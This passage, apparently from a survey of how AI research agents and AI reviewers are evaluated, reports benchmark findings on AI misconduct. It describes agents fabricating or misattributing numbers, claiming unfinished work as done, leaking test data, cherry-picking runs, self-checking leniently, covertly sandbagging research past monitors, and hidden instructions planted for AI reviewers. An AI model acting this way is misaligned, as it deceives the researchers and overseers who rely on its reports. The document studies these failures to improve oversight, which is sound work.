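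When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some of this difference is expected, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected after they read the AI reviews, but most rejected it after reading the human ones.

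In the planted-error benchmark, mixing model families had no consistent advantage either. Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, beat GPT-5.5 with the long prompt by 9.3 points in astrophysics but scored 4.4 points lower in machine learning, a difference that was not significant. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a more concise version of the long prompt, Skepthical led by 1.7 points in astrophysics and 0.6 in machine learning, and neither lead was significant.

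Models can differ greatly in strictness and still miss the same flaws. *No. 032* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes a preprint in which review recommendations for the same papers varied sixfold between models. The later *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team used a coordinator, an executor and a reviewer in a protein design competition. The separate reviewer helped, but it shared assumptions with the other agents.

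A fair test would compare reviewers from eight model families with eight copies of the best single model. Until someone runs that test, using a second family is a reasonable precaution, as long as each reviewer finishes before seeing the others' reviews. Giving one reviewer the code probably helps more than adding a reviewer from another family that reads only the text.

### Early evidence from Agents4Science

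Agents4Science, the 2025 conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper, also used AI agents as reviewers. Its results are early evidence, since all three reviewer models are now more than a year old. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that each model scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then read the 79 papers with the highest scores, without seeing the AI reviews:

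| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models agreed moderately on which papers were better (their scores had an average correlation of 0.48) but not on how good the papers were. Gemini called one submission "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless", but the human expert thought that its experiments were incomplete or that its authors had shown only the positive results.

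All three AI reviewers noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its content, and one reviewer found two different values for the same statistic. A separate program searched the web for every cited work and flagged possibly made-up citations in about 56% of submissions.

### Papers that please AI reviewers

When a pipeline revises its papers until a reviewer approves them, it optimizes for the review as it would for any other score. Crude manipulation of AI reviewers is already a problem. Bianchi and colleagues caught attempts in two submissions, and Torres reports that researchers have since hidden instructions to AI reviewers in published figures.

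An agent can also get a good review without tricking the reviewer, by writing the kind of paper the reviewer favours. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI reviewers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. Both kinds of AI reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' study credited honest negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength. A pipeline optimised for such reviewers might produce careful, narrow papers that test very little. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study moved in this direction when they responded to repeated rejections by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

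High marks from an AI reviewer are weak evidence of good research. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 027* that ScientistTwo, a multi-agent system from Google, writes papers that AI reviewers score higher than human-written papers accepted at three major conferences. Even with these scores, someone still has to check the experiments in the papers.

### A laboratory whose agents can reject work

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in which AI agents ran a physics study in October 2026. One agent, called the principal investigator (PI), can reject ideas, experimental designs and results. Other agents propose questions, check the mathematics, run the instruments and coordinate the work. People built the apparatus and set its safety limits.

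The agents studied defects in diamond that respond to microwave pulses. Over about 30 hours, the PI rejected 75 proposals, including everything in the first 17 batches. The PI usually rejected a proposal because its result was already known, its logic was faulty, its question was unimportant or nobody could test it. Although the proposers could not see one another's work, they kept returning to the same ideas, which accounted for 52 of 56 fresh proposals. A manager agent then banned those ideas, and the next nine proposals covered seven new directions.

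The successful question came from a rejected proposal that the PI named as the best starting point. A new group of proposers revised it using the PI's criticism. The question was how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the defects' average response to any sequence of up to L pulses. The proposers showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements were enough. The PI then proved that the exact minimum is L² + 1, which reduces the number for three pulses from 91 to 10.

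The PI also rejected the first experimental design, because ordinary interpolation would have made the same predictions as the new law. Under the second design, interpolation predicted a signal of zero and the law did not. The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria, but two control measurements failed, so the PI ruled the run inconclusive. The experimentalist agent found that the signal had drifted by 7.6% over the morning and jumped by another 2.9% when someone switched on the room lights. The agents changed the measurement procedure but kept the criteria. The next run passed every check, with a signal of 40.0 ± 0.4 against a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3.

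A pipeline that checked only the accuracy criteria would have published the first run and reached a conclusion that turned out to be right, but on unsound evidence. The PI could insist on the controls because it had set them, along with the rules for an inconclusive result, before the measurements began.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how often such a PI makes the right decision. The PI judged the evidence for a law it had derived itself, so it was not an independent reviewer. The raw data stayed on the instrument computer, and the PI relied on the experimentalist's reports. The final reviewers were independent but saw only the manuscript, like the text-only referees at the Journal of Agent Research.

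### Review before the experiments begin

A reviewer can save the most computing time by stopping a bad experiment before it starts. Reading only text is also less of a limitation at this stage, because there is no code or results to check yet. *A Society of Researchers* therefore proposes that independent review should decide which projects receive computing time. In Research City, where the paper's team is trying this, a human announces a topic and a budget, and lead agents decide whether to apply. Three judges then score every proposal separately. One judges whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether the idea is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals receive funding until the budget runs out.

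By the time the paper was written, laboratories had submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens had become projects. One funded laboratory rebuilt an earlier experiment with stricter accounting and reported that it could train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less compute. The city's laboratories later disagreed about this claim.

The process evidently runs, but nobody has shown that it picks better projects. The team has not compared it with a central planner or an unorganised group using the same amount of compute. The judge of boldness scored proposals about 12 points lower than the other two judges on a 100-point scale, and the team doesn't know whether the judge is too harsh or the proposals too timid. If the city ranks proposals by their average score, a judge that is equally harsh on all of them doesn't affect the ranking, but one that is harsher on unusual proposals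 would change which ones get funded. Agents can also write proposals with very little effort, and one small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred.

In AutoScientists, agents likewise criticise proposals before using computing time on them. Gao and colleagues report that the system reached a target score 1.9 times as fast as Karpathy's single-agent program, but the two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the criticism contributed.

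### What wrongly rejected work costs

A reviewer with the power to block can stop good work as well as bad. In the running example, an average batch sends 0.95 useless changes and 0.26 useful ones past the first test. Suppose a reviewer can block them, and that it either objects as often as the journal's text-only referees did or runs each change four more times and applies the threshold of 0.82 points:

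| Reviewer | Useless changes accepted in 100 batches | Useful changes accepted in 100 batches | Share of accepted changes that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 26 | 78% |
| Text-only, can block | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Reruns each change, can block | 5 | 17 | 22% |

The text-only reviewer blocks 16 of the 26 useful changes, and the changes it accepts are hardly more reliable than before. The reviewer that reruns the experiments blocks 9 useful changes but also blocks nearly all the useless ones.

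Even an accurate reviewer can block too many papers if it treats every flaw as a reason to stop. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers with no planted errors, about seven per paper. A panel of models judged only about three of the 106 clearly false, so most of the papers probably did have small faults, and a reviewer that blocked a paper over any such fault would have passed almost none of them. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. For the stronger systems combined, the checks judged 30% of these objections false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so a pipeline should verify them before acting on them.

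Most studies give no way to tell how much good work their reviewers blocked. Nobody ran the 74 proposals that Mansouri's PI rejected and never revived, and human experts at Agents4Science read only papers that the AI reviewers had scored highly. A rejection does less harm if the work can return, as the successful question in the diamond study did. *A Society of Researchers* suggests a lottery among proposals close to the funding line, to stop agents with a good reputation from winning every time. If the lottery also funded some proposals that the judges had ranked just below that line, the results of those proposals would show how often the judges were wrong.

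## Auditing the code and logs behind a report

The editor at the Journal of Agent Research found errors in three submissions by reading their code. An auditor, either a person or an AI agent, looks for such errors systematically by tracing each claim in a report back to the run that is supposed to support it.

### Tracing one claim

Suppose that one of the 20 changes in the running example is a slower warm-up, and that the pipeline's paper gives it a gain of 2.1 points. An auditor with the full record can check this claim in five steps:

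1. Write down what the claim asserts. Here it asserts that two recipes differ only in their warm-up, that both ran on the same benchmark, and that their scores differ by 2.1 points. A vaguer claim, such as "warm-up improves training dynamics", gives the auditor nothing to check.
2. Find the number everywhere it appears in the paper. If the abstract has 2.1 and the results table has 1.2, somebody miscopied one of them. This step doesn't need the record, so a text-only referee can do it too.
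3. Trace the number to an output file. A gain is a difference, so the auditor needs two scores, one from the baseline and one from the new recipe. If no file contains them, the writer may have invented the gain, or the pipeline may have failed to save its output. If the scores belong to a different change, the number is real but the claim has no support.
4. Trace the file to the code that ran. The program in the project folder may be a later version, so the auditor compares it with the times, settings and data in the log. This step can expose a stored answer, a test on a small part of the data, or a setting that an agent deleted to stop a crash.
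5. Check that the code tests the claim. The comparison can still be unfair even if everything matches up to this point, as when an AutoResearchEval agent gave recent values to only one of its two forecasting models.

Software can do much of the matching in steps 2 to 4. Step 5 requires someone who understands the experiment.

To find selective emphasis, the auditor also has to list every run in the logs and ask why the paper mentions only one. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the InnovationEval benchmark. Agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection, but an auditor who traced only the submitted results would have found a real run behind each one.

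When several agents share the work, the record can also show where a mistake was introduced. If the analyst's file describes the 2.1 points as the result of a single run and the writer's draft does not, the caveat was lost between the analyst and the writer.

### The same auditor with and without the record

Zhang and colleagues' two kinds of review differed in more than their access to the record. Luo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the auditor the same and changing only the material it had access to.

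They checked research projects from Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2 for the four kinds of failure from their earlier experiments. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half with the failure and half without. Some failures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so they added them by hand. To create a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

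The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions described one kind of failure and how to recognise it, and it had to answer yes or no. In one condition it saw the task description and the paper, and in the other it also saw the logs and code:

| Failure | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
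| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor was right 51.4% of the time with the paper alone, about as often as a coin flip, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code. The logs and code helped most with detecting leaked test data, a problem for which the auditor working from the paper alone had flagged sound projects more often than flawed ones. The code shows how the program split its data, which a paper rarely does.

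Luo and colleagues report that the improvement was significant for every kind of failure, with p-values below 10⁻⁷. But their percentages imply larger p-values for two kinds, about 0.002 for benchmark choice and 0.001 for selection by test score. Both are still significant after correcting for four tests.

Even with the full record, the auditor missed a third of the cases of selection by test score and raised false alarms about 30% of the sound projects. False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If only one project in ten had a given failure, the auditor's rates would give

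(0.1 × 0.783) / (0.1 × 0.783 + 0.9 × 0.300) ≈ 22%

so fewer than a quarter of its accusations would be right. With the paper alone, the figure would be about 11%, barely above the 10% that an auditor would get by accusing projects at random.

The auditor's instructions specified which failure to look for, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. But it was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better with the same evidence. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

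### How well AutoResearchEval's judge agreed with experts

An auditor without a specific suspicion has to search the whole study. The judge in AutoResearchEval searched whole studies for 45 failure patterns at once, and the percentages reported earlier from the 800 runs depend on how well it detected them.

Fei and colleagues tested the judge on 50 runs that three experts had also labelled. The experts refined the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85. The judge received the code, logs, data and reports, and could run programs. It had to cover every stage of the study and support each accusation with checkable evidence, such as a log line or an exact number. A separate program rejected analyses that were too thin, and the judge had to rewrite them.

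For comparison, Claude Opus 5 read only the transcript of each run, in a single call:

| | Single reading of the transcript | Judge with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that matched the experts' | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Share of its accusations that experts shared | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Share of the experts' findings that it caught | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The two kappas differ more than the percentages in the first row because most patterns are absent from any one run. Two labellers who marked patterns at random, but about as often as the judge and the experts did, would agree on roughly 68% of labels. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 32% the judge gets right:

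(0.921 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.75

Fei and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the files to find failures that the transcript doesn't reveal. That is plausible, and Luo and colleagues' results support it, but the judge in this test also had a detailed rubric, several steps and a quality check, so the test can't show how much the files alone helped. The judge's rules against common misjudgments came from earlier rounds of annotation, so its agreement may be somewhat too high if those rounds covered the same 50 runs.

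The judge's misses and false positives partly cancel out in the total count. It caught 80.7% of the failures the experts found, and 14.6% of the failures it reported were not among the experts' findings, so it reported about 0.807 / 0.854 = 94% as many failures as they did. The count for a single pattern could be further off in either direction. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for patterns that concern an agent's depth of thought, because experts agree more easily that a report contradicts a file than that an agent should have reconsidered its approach.

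### Fifteen problems set by scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, audited papers against conditions that scientists had set in advance. For this benchmark, released in October 2026, ten scientists, most of them current or former staff at US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. To the best of their knowledge, nobody had published any of these follow-ups, so there were no answers to compare with. About half of the problems have a goal other than a better score, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

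Nine single agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, had no time limit, and could resume an unfinished attempt up to five times. Its instructions contained every condition the judge would later apply, including that each number in the agent's paper must trace to a log entry.

The conditions form three gates:

- **Integrity:** the work contains no fabrication and no claims that the judge can't verify.
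- **Completeness:** the agent has handed in everything the task required, including the code and records.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the standard that the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

An AI model drafted the conditions from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. A judge agent running on GPT-6 Astra checked every paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three checks found that it was. Grading took 63 hours, about 3% of the 1,943 hours the agents spent producing the papers.

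No paper met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity gate. The judge often found more than one problem in the same paper:

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper didn't match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The agent claimed to have completed work that it hadn't done | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
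| A comparison or conclusion was misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreported the baseline's results | 15 |
| The agent presented hard-coded results as computed | 2 |

The top three problems are all disagreements between the paper and the record, which steps 3 and 4 of an audit expose. Only three agents wrote any papers that passed the integrity gate: GPT-6 Astra (11 of 15), GPT-5.6 Sol (6 of 15) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4 of 15). These three are among the newest models in the test, so the problem may be shrinking, but Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 each failed with all 15 of their papers.

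### What all-or-nothing grading does to the totals

A paper passed a gate only if it met every condition in it. Lee and colleagues also counted how many papers met at least 90% of the conditions:

| Gate | Met every condition | Met at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 12 |
| All three | 0 | at most 8 |

(The 8 is an upper limit that follows from each agent's separate results, because Lee and colleagues don't report how many papers passed all three gates at 90%.)

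Strict grading makes it hard for even a good paper to pass. Suppose a gate has 20 conditions and a paper has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. With an 84% chance per condition, close to GPT-6 Astra's average on the scientists' conditions, that falls to about 3%. An agent that nearly succeeds can therefore get the same strict score of zero as one that gets nowhere. The share of individual conditions met shows the difference, and on the scientists' conditions it ranged from 44% for GLM-5.3 to 84% for GPT-6 Astra.

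How much this matters depends on the gate. Under the 90% rule, only ten more papers passed the integrity gate, all by the three agents that already had some passes. The other six agents still had none because they met only 54% to 67% of the integrity conditions. Strict grading is also easier to justify for integrity, since one claim about an experiment that never ran is enough to make a paper unreliable.

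Strictness changes the result most at the completeness gate. The judge found inadequate files or records in 128 papers. Required records include a plan saved before the evaluation, logs for each training run and a list of what the agent had tried. Without the plan, an auditor can't tell whether the agent chose its measure before or after it saw the results, though the results may still be correct.

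### Real numbers attached to the wrong claims

Alfaqeeh and colleagues manually checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were not made up but came from a different experiment, measure or run in the agent's files.

In the running example, the writer might credit the 2.1-point gain to the slower warm-up when it came from a new learning-rate schedule. Both changes are in the same results folder, and the incorrect sentence would look like a correct one. A later agent would then add the wrong change to the recipe.

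A program that only checks whether a reported number appears somewhere in the files will miss most misattributed numbers. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of them. It can also accept invented numbers. If a study has saved 1,000 accuracies spread evenly between 70.0% and 80.0%, rounded to one decimal place, the search will find a match for almost any accuracy in that range.

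The team wrote a stricter program that doesn't use a language model. It compares the text around a number with the context of each saved result to check whether both describe the same thing. It also looks up slightly different numbers as decoys, to estimate how easily a number could match by chance. The program confirmed 85 claims, and human annotators agreed that 78 of them (92%) came from the right source.

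The program is reliable when it confirms a claim, but it confirmed only 23% of the claims it examined. Annotators could trace 57% of the unconfirmed claims in one sample and 72% in another, so a pipeline that deleted every unconfirmed number would remove more good claims than bad ones. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the good claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both, and having a person check the claims that the program can't confirm.

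These mix-ups happened in single agents that had run the experiments themselves, so they can happen without a handoff. A writer agent that receives a list of unlabeled gains is probably more likely to mix them up. FARS links each claim to a specific experiment and file before the writer starts, which should help if the Analysis Agent picks the right file.

### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor's verdicts may also need checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from a different company regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* papers with the same instructions, conditions and grading code. It passed twice as many of them as GPT-6 Astra had. Both judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which somewhat eases the concern that GPT-6 Astra favored its own model, whose papers it had marked highest. If the second judge were equally lenient with all 135 papers, about 42 would pass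 the integrity gate instead of 21. The choice of judge therefore affects the exact number, but probably not the main finding, since 42 is still less than a third of the papers.

Grading mistakes can be large when the work is difficult. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. Most of these marks came from grading errors, incorrect reference solutions or unclear questions. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of physics problems rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. As models make fewer mistakes, grading errors will account for a larger share of the disagreements between a model and its grader, unless the grader also improves.

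A November 2026 audit of astrophysics papers shows how this can go wrong in public. In a widely shared post on X, Casey Handmer reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped audit 50,000 papers and find nearly 1,000 major errors. The project's website listed 872. Durrett (2026) pointed out in *In defense of astrophysics* that most of the 50,000 papers had received only a shallow check for signs such as leftover chatbot text, copied passages and retractions, which had found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers (the 200 most cited and 459 added later).

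Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to check a few errors that the AI had reported in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 study of how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. According to the AI, the simulations matched observations only because the study had mixed different methods of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the study's wording was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and there was no error. The AI's proposed correction also relied heavily on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid using on its own.

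This is a failure at step 5. The AI could read the paper and the competing measurements, but it lacked experts' knowledge of which calibrations to trust. An agent auditing a pipeline's work in a specialised field could make the same kind of mistake, and its objection would look as precise as a correct one.

Durrett's criticism doesn't establish how many of the 872 errors are false, because Torrey checked only a few. Even a fairly good auditor would report some false errors. Experts reviewed 316 mistakes that the GPT-5-based checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) had flagged in published AI papers, and they confirmed 83.2% of them. With the same precision, a list of 872 errors would contain about 146 false ones, and an expert could easily find a few of those.

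The number of errors an auditor reports also depends on how many claims it checks. An auditor that checks 20 claims in each of 659 papers and wrongly objects to 5% of them would report about 660 errors even if the papers contained none. A long list of findings is therefore weak evidence of a good audit, just as one large gain among the 20 training changes is weak evidence of a good idea.

Auditors have improved quickly at finding errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark of errors serious enough to require a correction or retraction, the best model found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the best detection rate in their tests on policy research rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% applies to papers with a single error. An auditor that finds nearly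 every error can still report so many false ones that the real ones are hard to pick out, and the team measured false alarms with an older model.

### Failures that leave no trace

An audit compares items in the record, so it can miss a failure that left nothing to compare, unless the auditor knows what should have been there. In one *Into the Unknown* run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two sizes, but its program for starting the experiments included them at only one size. The agent then used the same incomplete list to write a program that checked whether all experiments had finished. This program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent kept trusting this result in its later reviews.

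An auditor who started from the list of runs would agree with the agent. The auditor could find the four missing runs only by comparing the list with the original plan, and would miss them even then if the agent had also left them out of the plan.

Lee and colleagues read the full histories of 64 runs and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In 34, the agent identified a requirement it had missed but wrote up the shortfall or continued with a weaker solution instead of going back. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test whether the method transferred. It then stopped working on the method and wrote a paper reporting these results. An audit for honesty would find little wrong with such a paper, so the benchmark needs a separate gate for sufficiency.

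An improvement due to chance also passes all five steps, and only new runs can expose it. Deliberately poor effort is even harder to find, because a weak experiment that an agent chose on purpose can look the same as one it chose for lack of a better idea. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly missed cases in which one of its models covertly did poor research work.

A hypothesis that no agent considered does not appear in the record. Luo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs.

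*Into the Unknown* reduced this problem by listing, before any agent began, what a good follow-up needed. A missing analysis then counts as a failure even though no file records its absence. The judge found inadequate analysis or explanation in 104 papers and missed scientific targets in 83. But a list like this covers only what its author thought of, and a pipeline that chooses its own research question starts without such a list.

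## Testing a pipeline with known answers, planted errors and repeat runs

An audit starts from a finished study, so it has trouble finding what the study never recorded. Another approach is to give the pipeline a task whose correct outcome the tester already knows. The hidden-rule worlds tested handoffs this way. Five kinds of test do the same for a whole pipeline:

| Test | Failure it reveals | Warning sign |
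|---|---|---|
| Data with a known answer | Wrong calculations and missed effects | The pipeline reports a different answer or none |
| An impossible task | Overconfidence and metric gaming | The pipeline gives a confident answer anyway |
| Data with no effect to find | False discoveries, often from selection | The pipeline "finds" an effect |
| A planted error | Weak checks and the spread of errors | The error reaches the conclusion |
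| Repeat runs | Conclusions that depend on chance | The runs disagree by more than their stated uncertainty |

### Cosmology calculations with known answers

CMBAgent is a group of agents for research in astrophysics. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested it on 18 tasks. Fourteen of these were calculations with CAMB, a standard program in cosmology, and had reference solutions. A run scored zero if it produced no valid output. Otherwise its score was the accuracy of its settings multiplied by the accuracy of its results. Each setup attempted each task ten times:

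| Setup | Runs with valid output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

Access to the documentation raised the score from 0.15 to 0.85. The paper's abstract compares 0.85 with the near-zero score of the bare model, which also had no agents or tools. Without the documentation, about 47% of runs used roughly the right settings but still calculated the wrong curve. The code ran and the output had the right shape, so only comparison with the reference solution revealed the mistake.

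The average score of 0.85 also combines two tasks that almost always failed with 12 that averaged about 0.98. In one of the two failed tasks, most runs left out a setting that controls the units, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agents correctly calculated a quantity at every scale but then averaged it into a single number.

GPT-4o mini is far weaker than the models of late 2026, but the documentation also helped a stronger model. In *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents* (2025), CMBAgent's developers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 14 CAMB problems. The model consistently failed three of the most advanced problems without the documentation and did much better with it.

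### Four research problems

For the other four tasks, Rawat and Flek used CMBAgent's full system, in which specialised agents plan, carry out and criticise the work. They gave an estimate a score of 1 if it matched the published value and 0 if it was three or more standard errors away.

| Problem | Runs that finished | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy, from supernovae | 4 of 5 | 0.97 |
| Dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 |
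| How the size of planets depends on their mass | 5 of 5 | 0.73 |
| Galaxies that act as gravitational lenses | 1 of 5 | 0.00 |

The estimated mass of the dark matter differed between runs by a factor of almost 800. In one run the agents noted a sign of trouble in a plot, but none of the estimates included a caveat. In the planet runs, the results for how size depends on mass agreed for smaller planets but differed for larger ones, and the agents again gave no warning.

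The score of zero for gravitational lenses makes the agents' result look worse than it is. They estimated a ratio of 1.05, which is 3% above the published value of 1.019, and scored zero because the published value has a standard error of only 0.008. The published value is also an estimate, which a different choice of galaxies or method might move by a few percent, and any known-answer test is limited by the accuracy of its reference value.

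An easy test can make a pipeline look better than it is. In the running example, a tester could add a change known to improve the score by 3 points. The pipeline would accept it 91% of the time and appear sensitive. Testing with a 1-point improvement, the size the pipeline is meant to detect, would reveal the premature dismissal, because the pipeline would accept that change only 26% of the time.

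### Questions without an answer

The supernova problem included an impossible task, which was to determine how fast the universe is expanding. Supernova data of this kind can show how much of the universe is dark energy, but they can't give the expansion rate unless an independent measurement fixes the distances. All the completed runs got the amount of dark energy right, but they also reported an expansion rate. According to Rawat and Flek, that rate reflected only the range of 50 to 90 that the agents had allowed at the start.

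Rawat and Flek's prompt asked the agents to add the expansion rate to the model, although Rawat and Flek fault them for adding it against instructions. The agents' real mistake was presenting the result as a measurement without a warning.

Impossible tasks can also reveal metric gaming. For example, Luo and colleagues flipped labels, which limited the score a pipeline could legitimately reach, so a higher score showed that something had gone wrong.

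A pipeline could pass such a test by declining every hard question. Pairing each impossible task with a solvable version prevents this. For example, testers could give the supernova task once as it is and once with an independent distance measurement. A good pipeline would report the expansion rate only when it has that measurement. The instructions also have to let agents report that the data can't answer the question, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were not free to do.

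### Data with nothing to find

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, on 11 datasets. Each came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It analysed each dataset 100 times with the original data and 100 times after the team shuffled every column independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

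The team also made changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming columns or telling the agent that the user strongly believed in a yes. It then applied two checks to each dataset:

- The **Yes check** asks whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50.
- The **Overlap check** asks whether the answers on real and shuffled data differ. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means that they are identical. The team required an overlap below 0.2.

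Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining dataset, on California schools, passed only the Yes check. Its average answer of 55.8 was slightly more positive than the 53.5 for a mortgage lending dataset that passed both checks. But its overlap was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the mortgage dataset, so the agent's yes for the schools dataset depended less on the data.

If the true answer is no, real and shuffled data should produce similar answers, so failing both checks is not a fault in the agent. A yes on shuffled data is the warning sign, and the agent sometimes gave a strong yes. In those runs it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

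A null test has to include every step that selects results. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, make this argument in theory. They measure the strength of a convincing result by the ratio

P(convincing result | the claim is true) / P(convincing result | the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence. In the running example, a pipeline that tests 20 useless changes still finds at least one "improvement" 64% of the time. If one of the 20 changes works, this rises only to 72%. The ratio is 0.72 / 0.64, or about 1.1, so finding an improvement is almost no evidence that any of the changes works. A tester who ran only the last step, on one useless change at a time, would see a false improvement only 5% of the time and might approve the pipeline.

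One null run with no discovery is weak evidence that a pipeline rarely makes false discoveries. Even after 20 such runs, it could make them in as many as 14% of null runs (a 95% upper bound).

The null data also need to resemble real data. *When AI Does Science* (2025) used random sets of genes to check three radiation biology results from KOSMOS, an autonomous AI scientist. One was well supported, one plausible but unproven, and one false. But genes that work together also vary together, so a set of related genes can differ from a random set even if the hypothesis about them is wrong.

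Agents may recognise unrealistic null data. Shuffling every column separately can produce records that make no sense, such as a three-year-old with a mortgage. If an agent notices this and becomes more careful than usual, the test will underestimate how many false discoveries the agent makes in ordinary work. Shuffling only the outcome column is harder to spot because it keeps the relationships among the other columns intact. With real datasets, the agent may already know some of the answers from its training. This could have happened with Rewolinski and colleagues' datasets, which all come from published research.

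### Planted errors

Planted errors test the pipeline's own checks. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes how the developers inserted 65 defects into copies of their software, one at a time, and put each copy through automatic checks and a code review. For four of the six types of defect, they did this once with a test program that exposed the defect and once with one that missed it. The checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects.

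A reviewer that rejected nine in ten programs at random would stop about 58 of the 65 with planted defects, so the developers included copies with no planted defect for comparison. As reviewers, the three GPT models detected the most planted defects, but they also rejected the most copies without one. Most of their objections to these copies were about real weaknesses, so they may have been more strict than mistaken. A reviewer can reject a bad program for an unrelated reason, so the developers had a language model check whether the reviewer had identified the planted defect in each rejection.

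In automatic scoring, a reviewer that finds a real error instead of the planted one will appear to have raised a false alarm, as *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) points out. If an agent writes the planted errors, someone also has to confirm that they are errors and not acceptable alternatives.

What a test measures depends on where in the pipeline it starts and stops. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes planting errors in a finished paper and rerunning only the auditor agents, three times. An error counted as found if an auditor flagged its sentence. This tests the auditors alone, so it doesn't show whether the writer would have fixed the sentence. *DISCERN* (2026), which tested eight agents on data problems, misleading comparisons and unsupported interpretations, found that an agent can recognise a limitation and still not account for it in its conclusion.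 A test of the whole pipeline should therefore score the final claim.

### Repeat runs from different starting points

Repeat runs need no known answer, so a pipeline can use them on real research questions. Someone who saw only one of CMBAgent's five runs on NGC 3198 would have a single, confidently reported mass. Comparing it with the other four would show that the method was unreliable.

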